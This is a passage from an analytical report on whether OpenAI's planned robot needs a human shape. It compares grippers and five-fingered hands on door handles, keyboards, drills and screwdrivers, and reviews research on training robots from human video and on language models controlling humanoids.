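The mechanism is not yet dependable enough for daily use. With the robot's full weight on it, all 30 changes from feet to wheels succeeded, but three of the 30 from wheels to feet failed. At that rate, a robot that switched to its feet at every staircase would soon fail. Ning and colleagues mention loosened screws and overheated joints among the causes. These are ordinary engineering faults, and if OpenAI can avoid them, its humanoid could climb stairs on its feet and roll the rest of the time.

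## Using handles, keyboards and tools with hands or grippers

Whether a robot needs hands to use a door handle, keyboard or tool depends on how many places it has to touch at once, how hard it has to push or twist, and whether the object has to move within its grasp. Because these objects were designed for human hands, people who favour humanoids often conclude that a robot needs hands to use them.

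| Object | Typical force | Contacts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever handle | Up to 22 N | One | Press down, then push or pull the door |
| Keyboard | About 0.5 N per key | One, or two with Shift | Hit keys 19 mm apart |
| Power drill | About 17 N on the trigger | A firm grip and one free finger | Line up the bit, then pull the trigger |
| Screwdriver | About 1 N·m of twist for a small screw | A grip that can turn | Turn many times while pressing along the screw |

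### How hands and grippers work

A parallel gripper has two jaws that slide towards each other. One motor usually drives both, so the software only has to set where the gripper goes and how far it closes. *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025) describes two-fingered grippers as reliable, cheap and easy to control, but poor at moving an object within their grip. To turn a pen round, the robot has to swing its whole arm, or put the pen down and pick it up again.

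A suction cup holds an object because the air outside presses harder than the air inside. It can resist a pull of up to the pressure difference times the area of the cup. A cup 4 centimetres across, with the pressure inside 60 kilopascals lower than outside, can hold about 75 newtons, the weight of a 7.7-kilogram box. The cup needs only one exposed face, but that face has to be smooth enough to form a seal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a suction system that succeeded with 98% of basic objects and 58% of deliberately awkward ones.

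A tool changer is a coupling at the robot's wrist. One half stays on the arm and each tool has its own matching half, so the robot can leave its gripper in a rack and lock on a powered screwdriver. The coupling can also pass electricity, compressed air and data to the tool. In a fixed workstation the rack is always within reach, but a mobile robot has to carry the rack or keep going back to it.

Hands are much more complicated. Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025), in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, count about 24 degrees of freedom in the human hand. Its strongest muscles are in the forearm and pull on the finger bones through tendons. Many robot hands copy this arrangement, with motors in the forearm and cables running to the fingers. The fingers can then be slim, but the cables stretch, rub and sometimes break. Gears and rigid links are stiffer and need less maintenance,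 but the motors are then usually inside the hand, where they add weight and can be damaged by a hard knock. In a third design, direct drive, the motor turns the joint without gears, so the controller can estimate contact force from the motor instead of a separate force sensor.

A robot hand can have fewer motors than joints. The BarrettHand, a three-fingered hand common in laboratories, has eight degrees of freedom and four motors. Having fewer motors than joints can let the fingers fold round an object and adapt to its shape without software planning each joint's position.

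Some hands also have touch sensors. One kind has small magnets in a rubber skin, above chips that detect when the magnets move. Another has a camera inside the fingertip that films a soft gel as it deforms. These sensors can be sensitive, but researchers make little use of them. Of the 62 systems in Fabisch's review that tracked their own joint positions, only 18 also used touch, and seven of those used it only to detect contact. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots cannot become dexterous without far more touch data.

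Robot hands also have a weaker grip than human hands. Fabisch and colleagues cite a grip force of 662 newtons for a strong young man. In *Electrostatic Clutch-Based Mechanical Multiplexer with Increased Force Capability* (2025), a robot hand held a power drill with 55 newtons when its fingers first closed together, and with 119 newtons after it tightened each finger separately. The tests differed, but the gap is large. Electric motors produce about 100 watts per kilogram and muscle about 500, so a motor-driven hand with human strength tends to be bulky.

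Giving every joint in a hand its own motor adds weight, size, cost and parts that can fail. If, for illustration, each motor and its transmission had a 1% chance of failing in a month, a one-motor gripper would fail in 1% of months and a 20-motor hand in 18%. A hand has to do a lot more useful work than a gripper to justify this disadvantage.

### Lever handles

A robot can work a lever door handle without fingers. US accessibility standards require that a person can work a door handle with one hand, without gripping tightly, pinching or twisting the wrist. A closed fist can push a lever down, and so can almost any rigid part of a robot that can reach the handle and press with 22 newtons. To pull the door open, the robot has to hook something behind the lever, which one jaw of a gripper can do.

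A self-closing door is harder to get through because the robot has to hold it open as it moves. The roboticist Benjie Holson included this task in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of household challenges for humanoids published in September 2025. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robot had completed it by December with a simple gripper. Across all the tasks, the company's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. That is too unreliable for daily use, but the gripper was evidently adequate.

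Turning a round knob takes a grip and a twist, and a gripper with two jaws can do both. Holson found the lever door difficult because the robot had to coordinate its arm with the rest of its body, and a five-fingered hand would not make that easier.

### Keyboards

A typical keyboard key takes about half a newton of force to press and moves a few millimetres. One finger or a rubber-tipped rod can press it. Ten fingers can type faster and hold down several keys at once, although most operating systems have a setting that lets the user press Shift and the next key one after the other.

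Altman's example of the computer, as IT之家 reported it, applies to the keyboard but not to the computer itself, which receives only electrical signals. Software can send those signals directly, as OpenAI's models already do. A robot typing into a spreadsheet would therefore be much slower than a program on the same computer.

Physical typing still matters when software can't connect to a machine. Security staff keep some computers off every network. Old factory machines may have a built-in keypad and no data connection, and a crashed server may accept input only from a keyboard plugged into it. Door keypads, lift buttons and payment terminals are similar.

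Even then, a small device plugged into the keyboard port can often do the job for far less than a humanoid would cost. It imitates a keyboard and takes its instructions from elsewhere. A robot is still useful where the machine has no such port or site rules forbid plugging anything in, because it can press the keys and read the screen with a camera without altering the machine. This use is narrow, though, and pressing the keys takes only a steady arm and one fingertip.

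### Power drills

Of the four examples, the power drill is the best one for a human-like hand, because the hand has to hold the tool and operate it at the same time. *IM-ENGINE* (2026) counts a grasp on a drill as usable only if the index finger is on or right beside the trigger and the other fingers wrap round the handle. *HiFun* (2026), which trains robot hands to drive screws with a drill, notes that the bit has to be in line with the screw before the finger pulls the trigger. If the finger pulls too early or presses too hard, the hand can shift and lose the alignment.

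A robot hand with the right shape may still be unable to work a tool's controls. In the clutch experiment, the drill's trigger needed 16.9 newtons of force and the robot's finger bent in the wrong place to pull it properly, so the researchers replaced it with one that needed 1.32 newtons. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a commercial five-fingered hand very often could not press the button on a drill, so the team weakened the spring. They also bent the lever on an ice-cream scoop because the thumb could not reach it.

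Both teams had to alter the tool to suit the hand, which undermines the usual argument that a human shape lets a robot use people's tools unchanged. Stronger hands may solve this, since a motor can pull a 17-newton trigger, but for now a five-fingered hand does not guarantee that a robot can use a tool designed for people.

Holding a drill is also much easier than holding it correctly. *GOTT* (2026) compared ways of choosing a grasp in 20 scenes. To succeed, the robot had to take the drill by its handle and turn it 45 degrees without dropping it. When the software chose at random among stable grasps, the robot picked up the drill every time but completed only 20% of the trials. When it chose grasps with the task in mind, it completed 50 to 65%. The same hardware did up to three times better with better choices, which supports Altman's view that the brain matters more than the body. (The robot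 did not have to run the drill, so using it for real would presumably be harder.)

Simple grippers have trouble pulling a tool's trigger because both jaws are holding the handle. *ARTiS* (2026) tested an adaptive gripper that moulds its palm to the tool before closing its fingers. In 30 trials with each of several tools, it gripped and used a hammer every time. It also gripped one of the drills every time, but never managed to use it.

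A robot with grippers can hold a drill with one arm and pull the trigger with the other. If it drills often, its owner can instead fit a drill motor directly to its tool changer and switch it on electrically. That is probably the better solution in a workshop, but the case for fingers is stronger for a home robot that has to use whatever drill is in the cupboard.

### Screwdrivers

A person's forearm turns through about half a circle, so someone driving a screw has to roll the handle between the fingers or keep letting go and gripping again. The hand also has to press down and stay in line with the screw.

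The twisting force itself is not a problem for a gripper. If each of two jaws presses on a handle of diameter *D* with force *N*, and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, the largest torque they can apply is

*T* = *μND*

Applying a torque of 1 newton-metre to a 3-centimetre handle takes a grip force of 67 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. The hard part for a hand is to keep turning the handle without losing its grip.

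Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, taught a five-fingered hand with 12 degrees of freedom to turn a screw with a screwdriver. The hand first learned a turning motion in simulation. A person then guided the arm while the hand repeated that motion on a real screw, and the team trained the final controller on 72 recordings of this. In ten trials, the controller completed an average of 95% of the required turns when it had touch sensing and a short memory of recent movements, and 69% when it had neither. A person had already placed the screwdriver in the screw. When the robot fully tightened the screw, it took an average of 188 seconds, compared with a few seconds for an electric screwdriver.

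*SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tools with a more complex hand, one with 22 degrees of freedom. The robot attempted 24 tasks five times each, using 12 hammers, markers, erasers, brushes, spatulas and screwdrivers that were absent from its training. Screwdrivers were the hardest, even though the robot only had to spin them in the air. The score measured how much of a demonstrated movement the robot reproduced to within 2 centimetres, not whether it drove a nail or a screw. The robot lost track of the tool's position in 44% of the failures and dropped the tool in 35%.

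A robot can turn a screwdriver differently from a person. On many robot arms, the last joint can turn a full circle or more. If the gripper holds the screwdriver in line with that joint, the wrist can turn it while the jaws stay closed. This works if there is room behind the screw for the whole arm.

When the arm has little room to move, it helps if the robot can move a tool within its hand. Kedia and colleagues showed this by having their robot sweep a table with a brush. When the brush started in a convenient position, the robot could sweep without changing its grip. When the brush lay sideways and had to turn 90 degrees, the arm hit the table if the robot kept its grip fixed, but the robot succeeded if it turned the brush with its fingers. This ability could let a robot do jobs under a sink or inside a cabinet that it otherwise couldn't start.

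### How many fingers a robot needs

*The GRASP Taxonomy of Human Grasp Types* (Feix, Romero and colleagues, 2016) sorts stable one-handed grasps into 33 types by which parts of the hand press against each other, where the thumb is, and which fingers work together as one. A fist round a hammer is one type and a pinch on a needle is another. The list excludes pressing a switch because the hand doesn't hold the switch.

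A robot does not need 33 different abilities to cover the list, because several fingers often do the same job. Fabisch and colleagues report that in most grasp types only three fingers exert force, while the others make fine adjustments. They also cite a study in which the three-fingered BarrettHand reproduced ten of 12 human grasps for holding several objects at once. Neither figure measures the share of a day's work that a simple gripper could do, since people use some grasps far more often than others.

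The most direct test of finger number comes from Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*. They took one robot hand and locked some of its joints to make four versions: two fingers, three fingers, five fingers, and five fingers that could also spread sideways. One operator controlled all four through a motion-capture glove. There were 18 tasks, generally with 20 recorded trials for each version, and the score for each was

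Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

where speed is relative to a person doing the same task.

All four versions could pick up all six test objects. A third finger made the grasps much steadier, but going from three fingers to five without sideways movement helped little. Sideways movement mattered more than the extra fingers in some tasks, such as using chopsticks, which only some versions could do. The versions performed about equally at using scissors, pinching and unscrewing a thread. The objects were sized for human hands, which may have favoured five fingers, yet the gain from the last two was still small. But the two-fingered version had a thumb and a finger with five degrees of freedom, so an ordinary gripper might have done worse.

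A third finger helps because it can spread the contacts along the handle. If a gripper holds a hammer level, 20 centimetres from its half-kilogram head, the head's weight twists the handle between the jaws with a torque of about 1 newton-metre. With round pads 2 centimetres across and a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.5, each jaw must press with nearly 150 newtons to stop the handle from rotating. Two contacts 8 centimetres apart along the handle can hold the same hammer by pushing up at the front and down at the back, with no more than about 17 newtons each. Swinging the hammer takes far more force, but spreading out the contacts still helps.

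Robots can handle objects and tools without humanlike fingers. *Grasp EveryThing (GET)* (2025) describes a gripper with three fingers and only one degree of freedom. Under remote control, it outperformed two kinds of two-fingered gripper at using a toy hammer and spreading peanut butter, both of which twist the tool in the grasp. *Belt-Finger* (2026) describes a gripper with two fingers covered in moving belts, which can roll or slide an object while holding it. This gripper succeeded at all ten test tasks, while ordinary parallel fingers failed half the time.

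Fabisch's review of 125 papers found that hands with more fingers had performed a wider range of tasks (a correlation of 0.44), as had hands with more degrees of freedom (0.50). Neither measure significantly predicted how many ways a hand could move an object within its grasp. One gripper with two fingers and a single motor could move an object in three ways by pushing it against its surroundings. The correlations with task range are the best statistical support here for complex hands, though laboratories that own a complex hand may simply try more tasks with it.

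Holson thought that two of his challenges, turning a sock inside out and using a key, would require many fingers, and that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did all three with cameras and two-jawed grippers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson's response, "I was wrong on all those counts." Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges within months.

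The grippers had limits. One was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, though a narrower gripper might fix this. The robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, because peeling requires a fingertip to apply a lot of force precisely.

Fingers also let a hand do two jobs at once, such as holding a package and pressing a lift button. *HANDFUL* (2026) tested four tasks of this kind on a real robot, with 15 trials of each. While holding one object, the hand managed to press a button in eight trials, twist a knob in six, pull a drawer in six and pick up a second object in four. A robot with two grippers could do the second job with its other arm, unless it needed that arm for something else.

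The design of a hand can matter as much as the choice between a hand and a gripper. *PACT* (2026) compared three multi-fingered hands on ten everyday objects, with five trials per object. The best hand lifted and held the object in 43 of 50 trials, the second in 32 and the worst in 16. The worst hand touched objects only with its fingertips and never formed a continuous surface to hold them against. All this suggests that the sensible default for a general-purpose robot in 2026 is a strong gripper with three fingers, or with two that can move an object between them. A five-fingered hand seems worth its cost where the robot must often use triggers made for people, work in cramped spaces or do jobs one-handed.

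### Arms without legs

None of this evidence supports giving robots legs. Liconti, Hsieh and Kedia all mounted their robot hands on standard arms without legs. For the home, Holson prefers what he calls a "centaur", with arms and a head on wheels.

A wide base is often better for forceful work. Drilling into a wall might take a push of 50 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres. By the same calculation as for the door, the reaction would move the centre of pressure under a 30-kilogram humanoid by 20 centimetres, twice the margin of its feet. The robot would have to place one foot well back to stay balanced. Under Momaro, the shift would be about 11 centimetres, well within its margin.

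Arms may deserve more attention than fingers. Fabisch and colleagues cite research on artificial limbs that found a flexible wrist matters more than dexterous fingers. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom, one more than it needs to put the hand in any position and orientation. The extra one lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays still, which helps when reaching round a pipe or into a cupboard.

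A robot's joints can also turn much further than a person's, as the hips, waist and neck do on the electric version of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, introduced in 2024. Atlas can pick something up from a shelf, turn its upper body and put the object on a bench behind it without moving its feet. This saves time and space in a narrow aisle, and a wheeled humanoid could have the same waist.

Tools and handles limit how big a hand can be and where it has to press, but they leave engineers free to choose the number of fingers and how far the joints turn. People born with six working fingers on a hand can tie their shoelaces with one hand, which most people cannot do with five fingers. Some robot hands with two opposing pairs of fingers and no humanlike thumb can move an object along all three axes and rotate it about each of them, using only four motors.

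## Whether a human shape makes a robot easier to train

A robot can use most handles and tools without a humanlike hand, but a human shape might still make it easier to train. People already do the jobs a general-purpose robot would have to learn, and filming them is cheap. A robot with a similar body might be able to copy them fairly directly.

The published quotations from Altman about OpenAI's robot do not include the argument that a human shape makes training easier. Figure made that argument in September 2025, saying that humanoids' "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own" (kinematics is the geometry of how a body moves), so they could learn directly from everyday video. Brooks, who quotes this to dispute it, also cites a report that Tesla had begun to train its Optimus humanoid from video alone. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they did chores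 such as folding T-shirts.

The argument is in some tension with Altman's view that the body's details matter much less than the brain. If a human shape gives the brain more to learn from, the body affects how good the brain can become, and OpenAI has a better reason to build a humanoid than the one he gave.

### How a robot learns from a person

Learning from human video usually takes five steps:

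1. A person does a task while wearing a camera on the head, and sometimes one on each wrist.
2. Software estimates how the camera moved and where the person's hands and fingers were in each frame.
3. More software converts those positions into movements the robot could make, which engineers call retargeting.
4. A model learns to predict the next second or two of movement from the camera images and a written instruction.
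5. Engineers correct the model with examples recorded on the robot itself.

The examples in the last step normally come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance while the robot records its camera images and joint positions. The operator might wear a headset and motion-capture gloves, or hold a second copy of the robot's arms and move it by hand. The second method works for arms of any shape. With a headset and gloves, software has to retarget the operator's movements to the robot in real time. Either way, the recordings contain the robot's own movements, so they need no further conversion. But each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

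The retargeting step is where a human shape should help most. For the arms, though, it often makes little difference. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe an arm's movement by the movement of the wrist alone:

Δ*W* = *W*₀⁻¹ *W*ₜ

Here *W*₀ and *W*ₜ are the wrist's position and orientation at the start and at time *t*. The result doesn't depend on where the person stood or how their head moved. The robot's controller then calculates the joint angles that would move its own wrist along the same path. The calculation doesn't involve the legs, and any arm that can reach the right places can follow the path, even if its shoulder and elbow are nothing like a person's.

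Fingers are harder. Zheng's software tracks 21 points on each human hand and looks for robot joint angles that reproduce them. A typical version of this calculation minimises

Σ ‖*r*ᵢ(*q*) − *s* *h*ᵢ‖²

over all the joint angles *q* that the robot's hand allows. *h*ᵢ is the position of point *i* on the human hand, *r*ᵢ(*q*) is the matching point on the robot's hand, and *s* corrects for the difference in size. If the robot's fingers are fewer or stiffer than a person's, even the best answer leaves a large error, and the robot copies the grasp only roughly.

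### Where the mapping breaks

Even a robot with the right joints can have limbs of the wrong length. Suppose a person's upper arm is 30 centimetres long, the forearm is 25, and the elbow is open at 120 degrees. The wrist is then about 48 centimetres from the shoulder. A robot whose arms are four-fifths as long will stop almost 10 centimetres short if it copies the elbow angle. It can't copy the wrist position either, because its arm reaches only 44 centimetres when straight. The robot has to lean forward or move closer, which the person in the video did not do.

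A much smaller error can ruin a task that depends on the fingers. Zheng's team compared three ways of describing the hand during training. When the model learned only the wrist's path, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. When it learned fingertip positions, small errors often led to joint positions that made no mechanical sense, and the robot lost its hold on cards and bottle caps. Converting the movement of each finger joint for the robot's hand worked most consistently. This is fairly good evidence that a robot with humanlike hand joints can learn more from human video, at least for delicate tasks.

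*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why fingers are so sensitive. When software estimates hand positions from video, its errors can hide a small finger movement more easily than a large arm movement. A slight error can also change which part of the finger touches the object, and a robot's hand may then need a different correction from a person's.

The video also doesn't record touch, and it shows a person's hand where the robot's camera will later show a metal one. Zheng's team dealt with the visual difference by filming a second, smaller set of examples in which people wore the same cameras as the robot, at matching viewpoints. This is easier to arrange when the robot has a camera at head height and a pair of arms below it, as a wheeled humanoid does.

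### Human lessons for robots with grippers

Robots that look nothing like people have learned from human video too. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used robots with two arms and simple grippers, some on mobile bases. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The team, mostly at Physical Intelligence, recorded 14 hours of people doing four household tasks. In each task, the people demonstrated something missing from the robot's own examples. The team then trained one version of the model on related robot examples alone and another on an even mix of robot examples and human video.

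| Task | What only the human video covered | Robot examples only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the others are scores for how many objects ended up in the right place. Without the human video, the robot could pack eggs but placed them without regard to colour.

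The team did not try to work out from the video when a gripper should open or close. The model learned arm movements from both people and robots, but it learned gripping only from robots. This avoids the hardest part of the mapping, but limits what we can conclude from the result about jobs that depend on the fingers.

Human video helped only if the model had already trained on data from robots doing many different tasks in many places. It helped most when the earlier training also included robots of other shapes. Training one model on data from differently shaped bodies, so that skills carry over between them, is called cross-embodiment learning.

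Kareer's team also compared human video with data from another robot. They recorded 400 demonstrations of table clearing on a UR5, a common industrial arm, and used them to train the original robots. The UR5 examples and the human video both improved the results, but neither helped as much as examples from the robots that would do the job. Human video was therefore useful in much the same way as data from a robot with a different body. If that holds generally, a humanoid's likeness to people helps but isn't essential, because training can bridge fairly large differences in shape.

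Human video replaced robot data better on some tasks than on others. For sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, human video was nearly as good as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For clearing the table, Kareer and colleagues report 25% with human data and 65% with data from the robot itself.

Google DeepMind's results with Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, also suggest that skills can transfer between robot shapes. The company used the same model on ALOHA 2, a pair of table-mounted arms with grippers, on a pair of Franka industrial arms, and on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. It reported that Apollo could do tasks the model had learned only on ALOHA 2, and that skills also transferred in the other direction. A company could therefore train a humanoid on examples collected with cheap fixed arms. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson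 and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a later Google model, Argon, taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a hole, but this example covers only one humanoid and one game, with no other shape for comparison.

### What more video adds

Human video is attractive mainly because people can record so much of it. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops and workshops. Their main test robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid whose base and torso they locked so that only its arms and five-fingered hands moved. Each hand had 22 degrees of freedom. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe.

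The robot's average score for task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, where 1 means completing the whole task. For most tasks, the robot also trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations. The error in predicting human hand movements fell along a smooth curve:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

The paper defines *D* as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so *D* is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, each doubling of the video cuts the error by about 0.002, and each further cut of that size takes twice as much video as the last. This soon becomes impractical with teleoperation but is much less of a problem with head cameras.

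The robot still needed some data of its own. Zheng's team added about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, covering 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot performed. The robot then learned a new task, folding a shirt, from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded in 88% of attempts. With one robot demonstration for each of three bottles, it unscrewed the caps in 55% of attempts. Without either the large video collection or the small matched set, it failed.

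The team also tested a Unitree G1, a legged humanoid with shorter arms and three-fingered hands. Training on human video raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, putting a pen in a container and plates in a rack, so the skills evidently carried over to a less human hand. The training did not affect how the G1 walked or balanced, because a separate controller handled both.

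*EgoStudy* tests more strictly what the extra video contributes. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. They tested two kinds of model, one of which also predicts upcoming video, on a pair of arms with five-fingered hands and on a simulated humanoid. Going from the least video to the most reduced error by 10 to 20% in predicting where the robot's wrists would move. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not improve consistently.

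The simulated humanoid's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% with the other. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either gain could be due to chance, although both models improved. The variety of the video had a much larger effect. When all the video came from a single collection, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as with a similar amount of video from several collections.

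The two studies' results on fingers conflict, possibly because Zheng's smooth curve shows the error in predicting how *people* move their hands, while Yuan's team measured the error on robot hands. A model can learn more about human fingers without learning how to move a robot's. The improvement in wrist movement is the more reliable finding, and an arm with a gripper can benefit from it as much as a humanoid can.

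Researchers also disagree about how useful an hour of human video is compared with an hour of robot data. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 hours of human video did about as well as one trained on 100 hours of robot data, which suggests that it takes ten hours of video to match one hour of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) compared 5,000 hours of human video with 5,000 hours of data from several types of robot and found that the video prepared a model better for unfamiliar situations. The results differ partly because *HumanNet* measured prediction error, while *HumanScale* tested how well the models coped outside their training. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a larger project, Dyna-2, which used a million hours of human video and got better predictions of movement even for robots the model had never trained on.

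None of these studies isolates the effect of a human shape. To do that, a study would have to test the same model, human video and tasks on a humanoid, a wheeled humanoid and a pair of arms with grippers, with equal amounts of robot data for each. Zheng's team used two robot bodies but gave them different tasks.

A person can also adapt to the robot's shape. Kareer's team mentions UMI, a hand-held gripper with two jaws that records its own movements as somebody works with it. The recording needs much less conversion because it already describes what a gripper did. Such devices make it hard to work naturally, as the team points out, so they are unlikely to produce millions of hours of everyday activity. But they let a robot with a very simple hand learn from people.

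Human examples might help legged robots in other ways. In the walking experiment by Choi, Kim and Kim, human motion data helped a G1 use less energy. People also kneel to reach low shelves and push drawers shut with a hip, and Brooks notes that skilled work can involve elbows, legs and feet, such as on machines with pedals. A legged humanoid could copy these movements more directly than a wheeled one. The studies of first-person video provide little evidence about this, because they record and score what the hands do.

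### Brooks's objection about touch

Brooks thinks this approach collects the wrong data. He argues that machine learning has done very well with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture each one and prepare it for a computer. Speech systems, for example, first split sound into bands of frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has equivalent technology for capturing, storing and playing back touch. A model that learns from video alone therefore never receives the touch information people rely on when they use their hands.

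That information is rich. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled with them and took about four times as long.

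Brooks also objects to what the models learn. Most learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next movement from what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in the question but doesn't make his argument wrong.

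The match experiment supports him less strongly than it first appears to, because the woman did eventually light the match using sight and her remaining senses. However, she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and could still feel the forces in her muscles.

Robots have since done tasks that should be very hard if the objection is right. Physical Intelligence's robots, relying on cameras alone, used a key and spread peanut butter. Holson, who works with Brooks, told Scientific American that more demonstrations had apparently made up for the missing sense of force. Zheng's robot used its syringe and separated its cards with a model that received images from three cameras but no touch data. The claim that robots cannot do any delicate work by vision alone is therefore out of date.

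These results are less of a reply to Brooks's criticism of *human video*. Physical Intelligence's robots learned the key and peanut-butter tasks from teleoperation, with hundreds of demonstrations on the robot itself. Such recordings can contain information about force even when the robot has no force sensor. Many controllers make an arm behave like a spring, so it pushes on an object with a force of roughly

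*F* = *k* (*x*₁ − *x*₂)

where *k* is the stiffness, *x*₁ is the position the operator commanded and *x*₂ is where the object stopped the arm. If *k* is 500 newtons per metre and the command is 1 centimetre past the surface, the arm pushes with 5 newtons. A model that learns to give the same command will push about as hard. In a video of a person, a finger resting on a table and a finger pressing on it look almost the same.

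Two results are what we would expect if Brooks were partly right. Yuan found that extra human video did not consistently improve finger predictions, and in the screwdriver experiment by Hsieh's team, the robot did much better with touch sensing and a short memory. Researchers are starting to record the missing information. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, the robot hand's touch sensors record the contact, and the wearer feels some of the force.

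The touch problem affects robots of every shape, but it weakens the case for humanoids in particular. If human video teaches only the path of the wrist, that matters little for a gripper. A five-fingered hand costs much more, and buyers would pay for it partly in the hope that video will teach the fingers too.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models may reduce the need for this kind of training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put several of them in control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

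OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Loading the dishwasher was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the rack in 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

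The result shows that a language model can operate a humanoid without first training on thousands of hours of human movement in that body. But Artificial Analysis used no other body for these tasks, so we can't tell whether the humanoid shape helped. A wheeled humanoid with the same arms could presumably have attempted the piano, the abacus and the dishwasher too. The failures suggest that the robot's hands, or the model's control of them, limited it much more than its mobility did.

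The walking result also needs careful interpretation, because a model can successfully direct a walking robot without having learned to balance. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

The same models also control robots that don't look human. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected the earlier GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The model could specify exact positions for a gripper, but it paused for seconds at a time to think. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks on two-armed workstations in tests by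 the robotics company XDOF, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The tasks included tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. The 41.2% cannot be compared with the 61 out of 100 on the humanoid, since the tasks differed and one test used real robots.

AI models can operate four-legged robots too. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 operated a robot dog and finished a set of tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest team of people, none of whom were robotics experts.

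Language models can also deal with an unfamiliar body by reading a description of it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which researchers withheld different kinds of information from the models. Without a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact, a model could try repeatedly and still not work out where to place the gripper. One model recognised a pot but picked it up awkwardly, then succeeded once the researchers told it to hold the handles. All four language models still did worse than a specialised robot model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

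The gap has been closing quickly. By late November, language models ranked first and second on the index of robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. If that continues, a description of the body and a few practice attempts could partly replace retargeting, and a robot would gain less from resembling the people in its training videos. This would support Altman's view that the brain matters more than the body, but it would weaken one of the better arguments for a humanoid.

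### Why OpenAI may want its own robots

Building its own robots could help OpenAI avoid the data shortage that held back its first robotics team. In the experiments on human video, even the models that learned most from people needed examples from the robot that would do the job. For clearing a table, Kareer's team found the robot examples much more useful than human video.

A company that owns the robots can record the tasks its model does worst, retrain the model and test it again on the same hardware. Mossalgue describes an OpenAI job listing that covers data-collection sites, operators, equipment downtime and the quality of the recordings. She also cites Figure's statement that it used about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour to train its Helix model.

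A fleet could produce far more than that. If *N* robots each work *h* hours a day for *d* days a year, and a share *u* of that time yields usable recordings, the fleet produces

*N* × *h* × *d* × *u*

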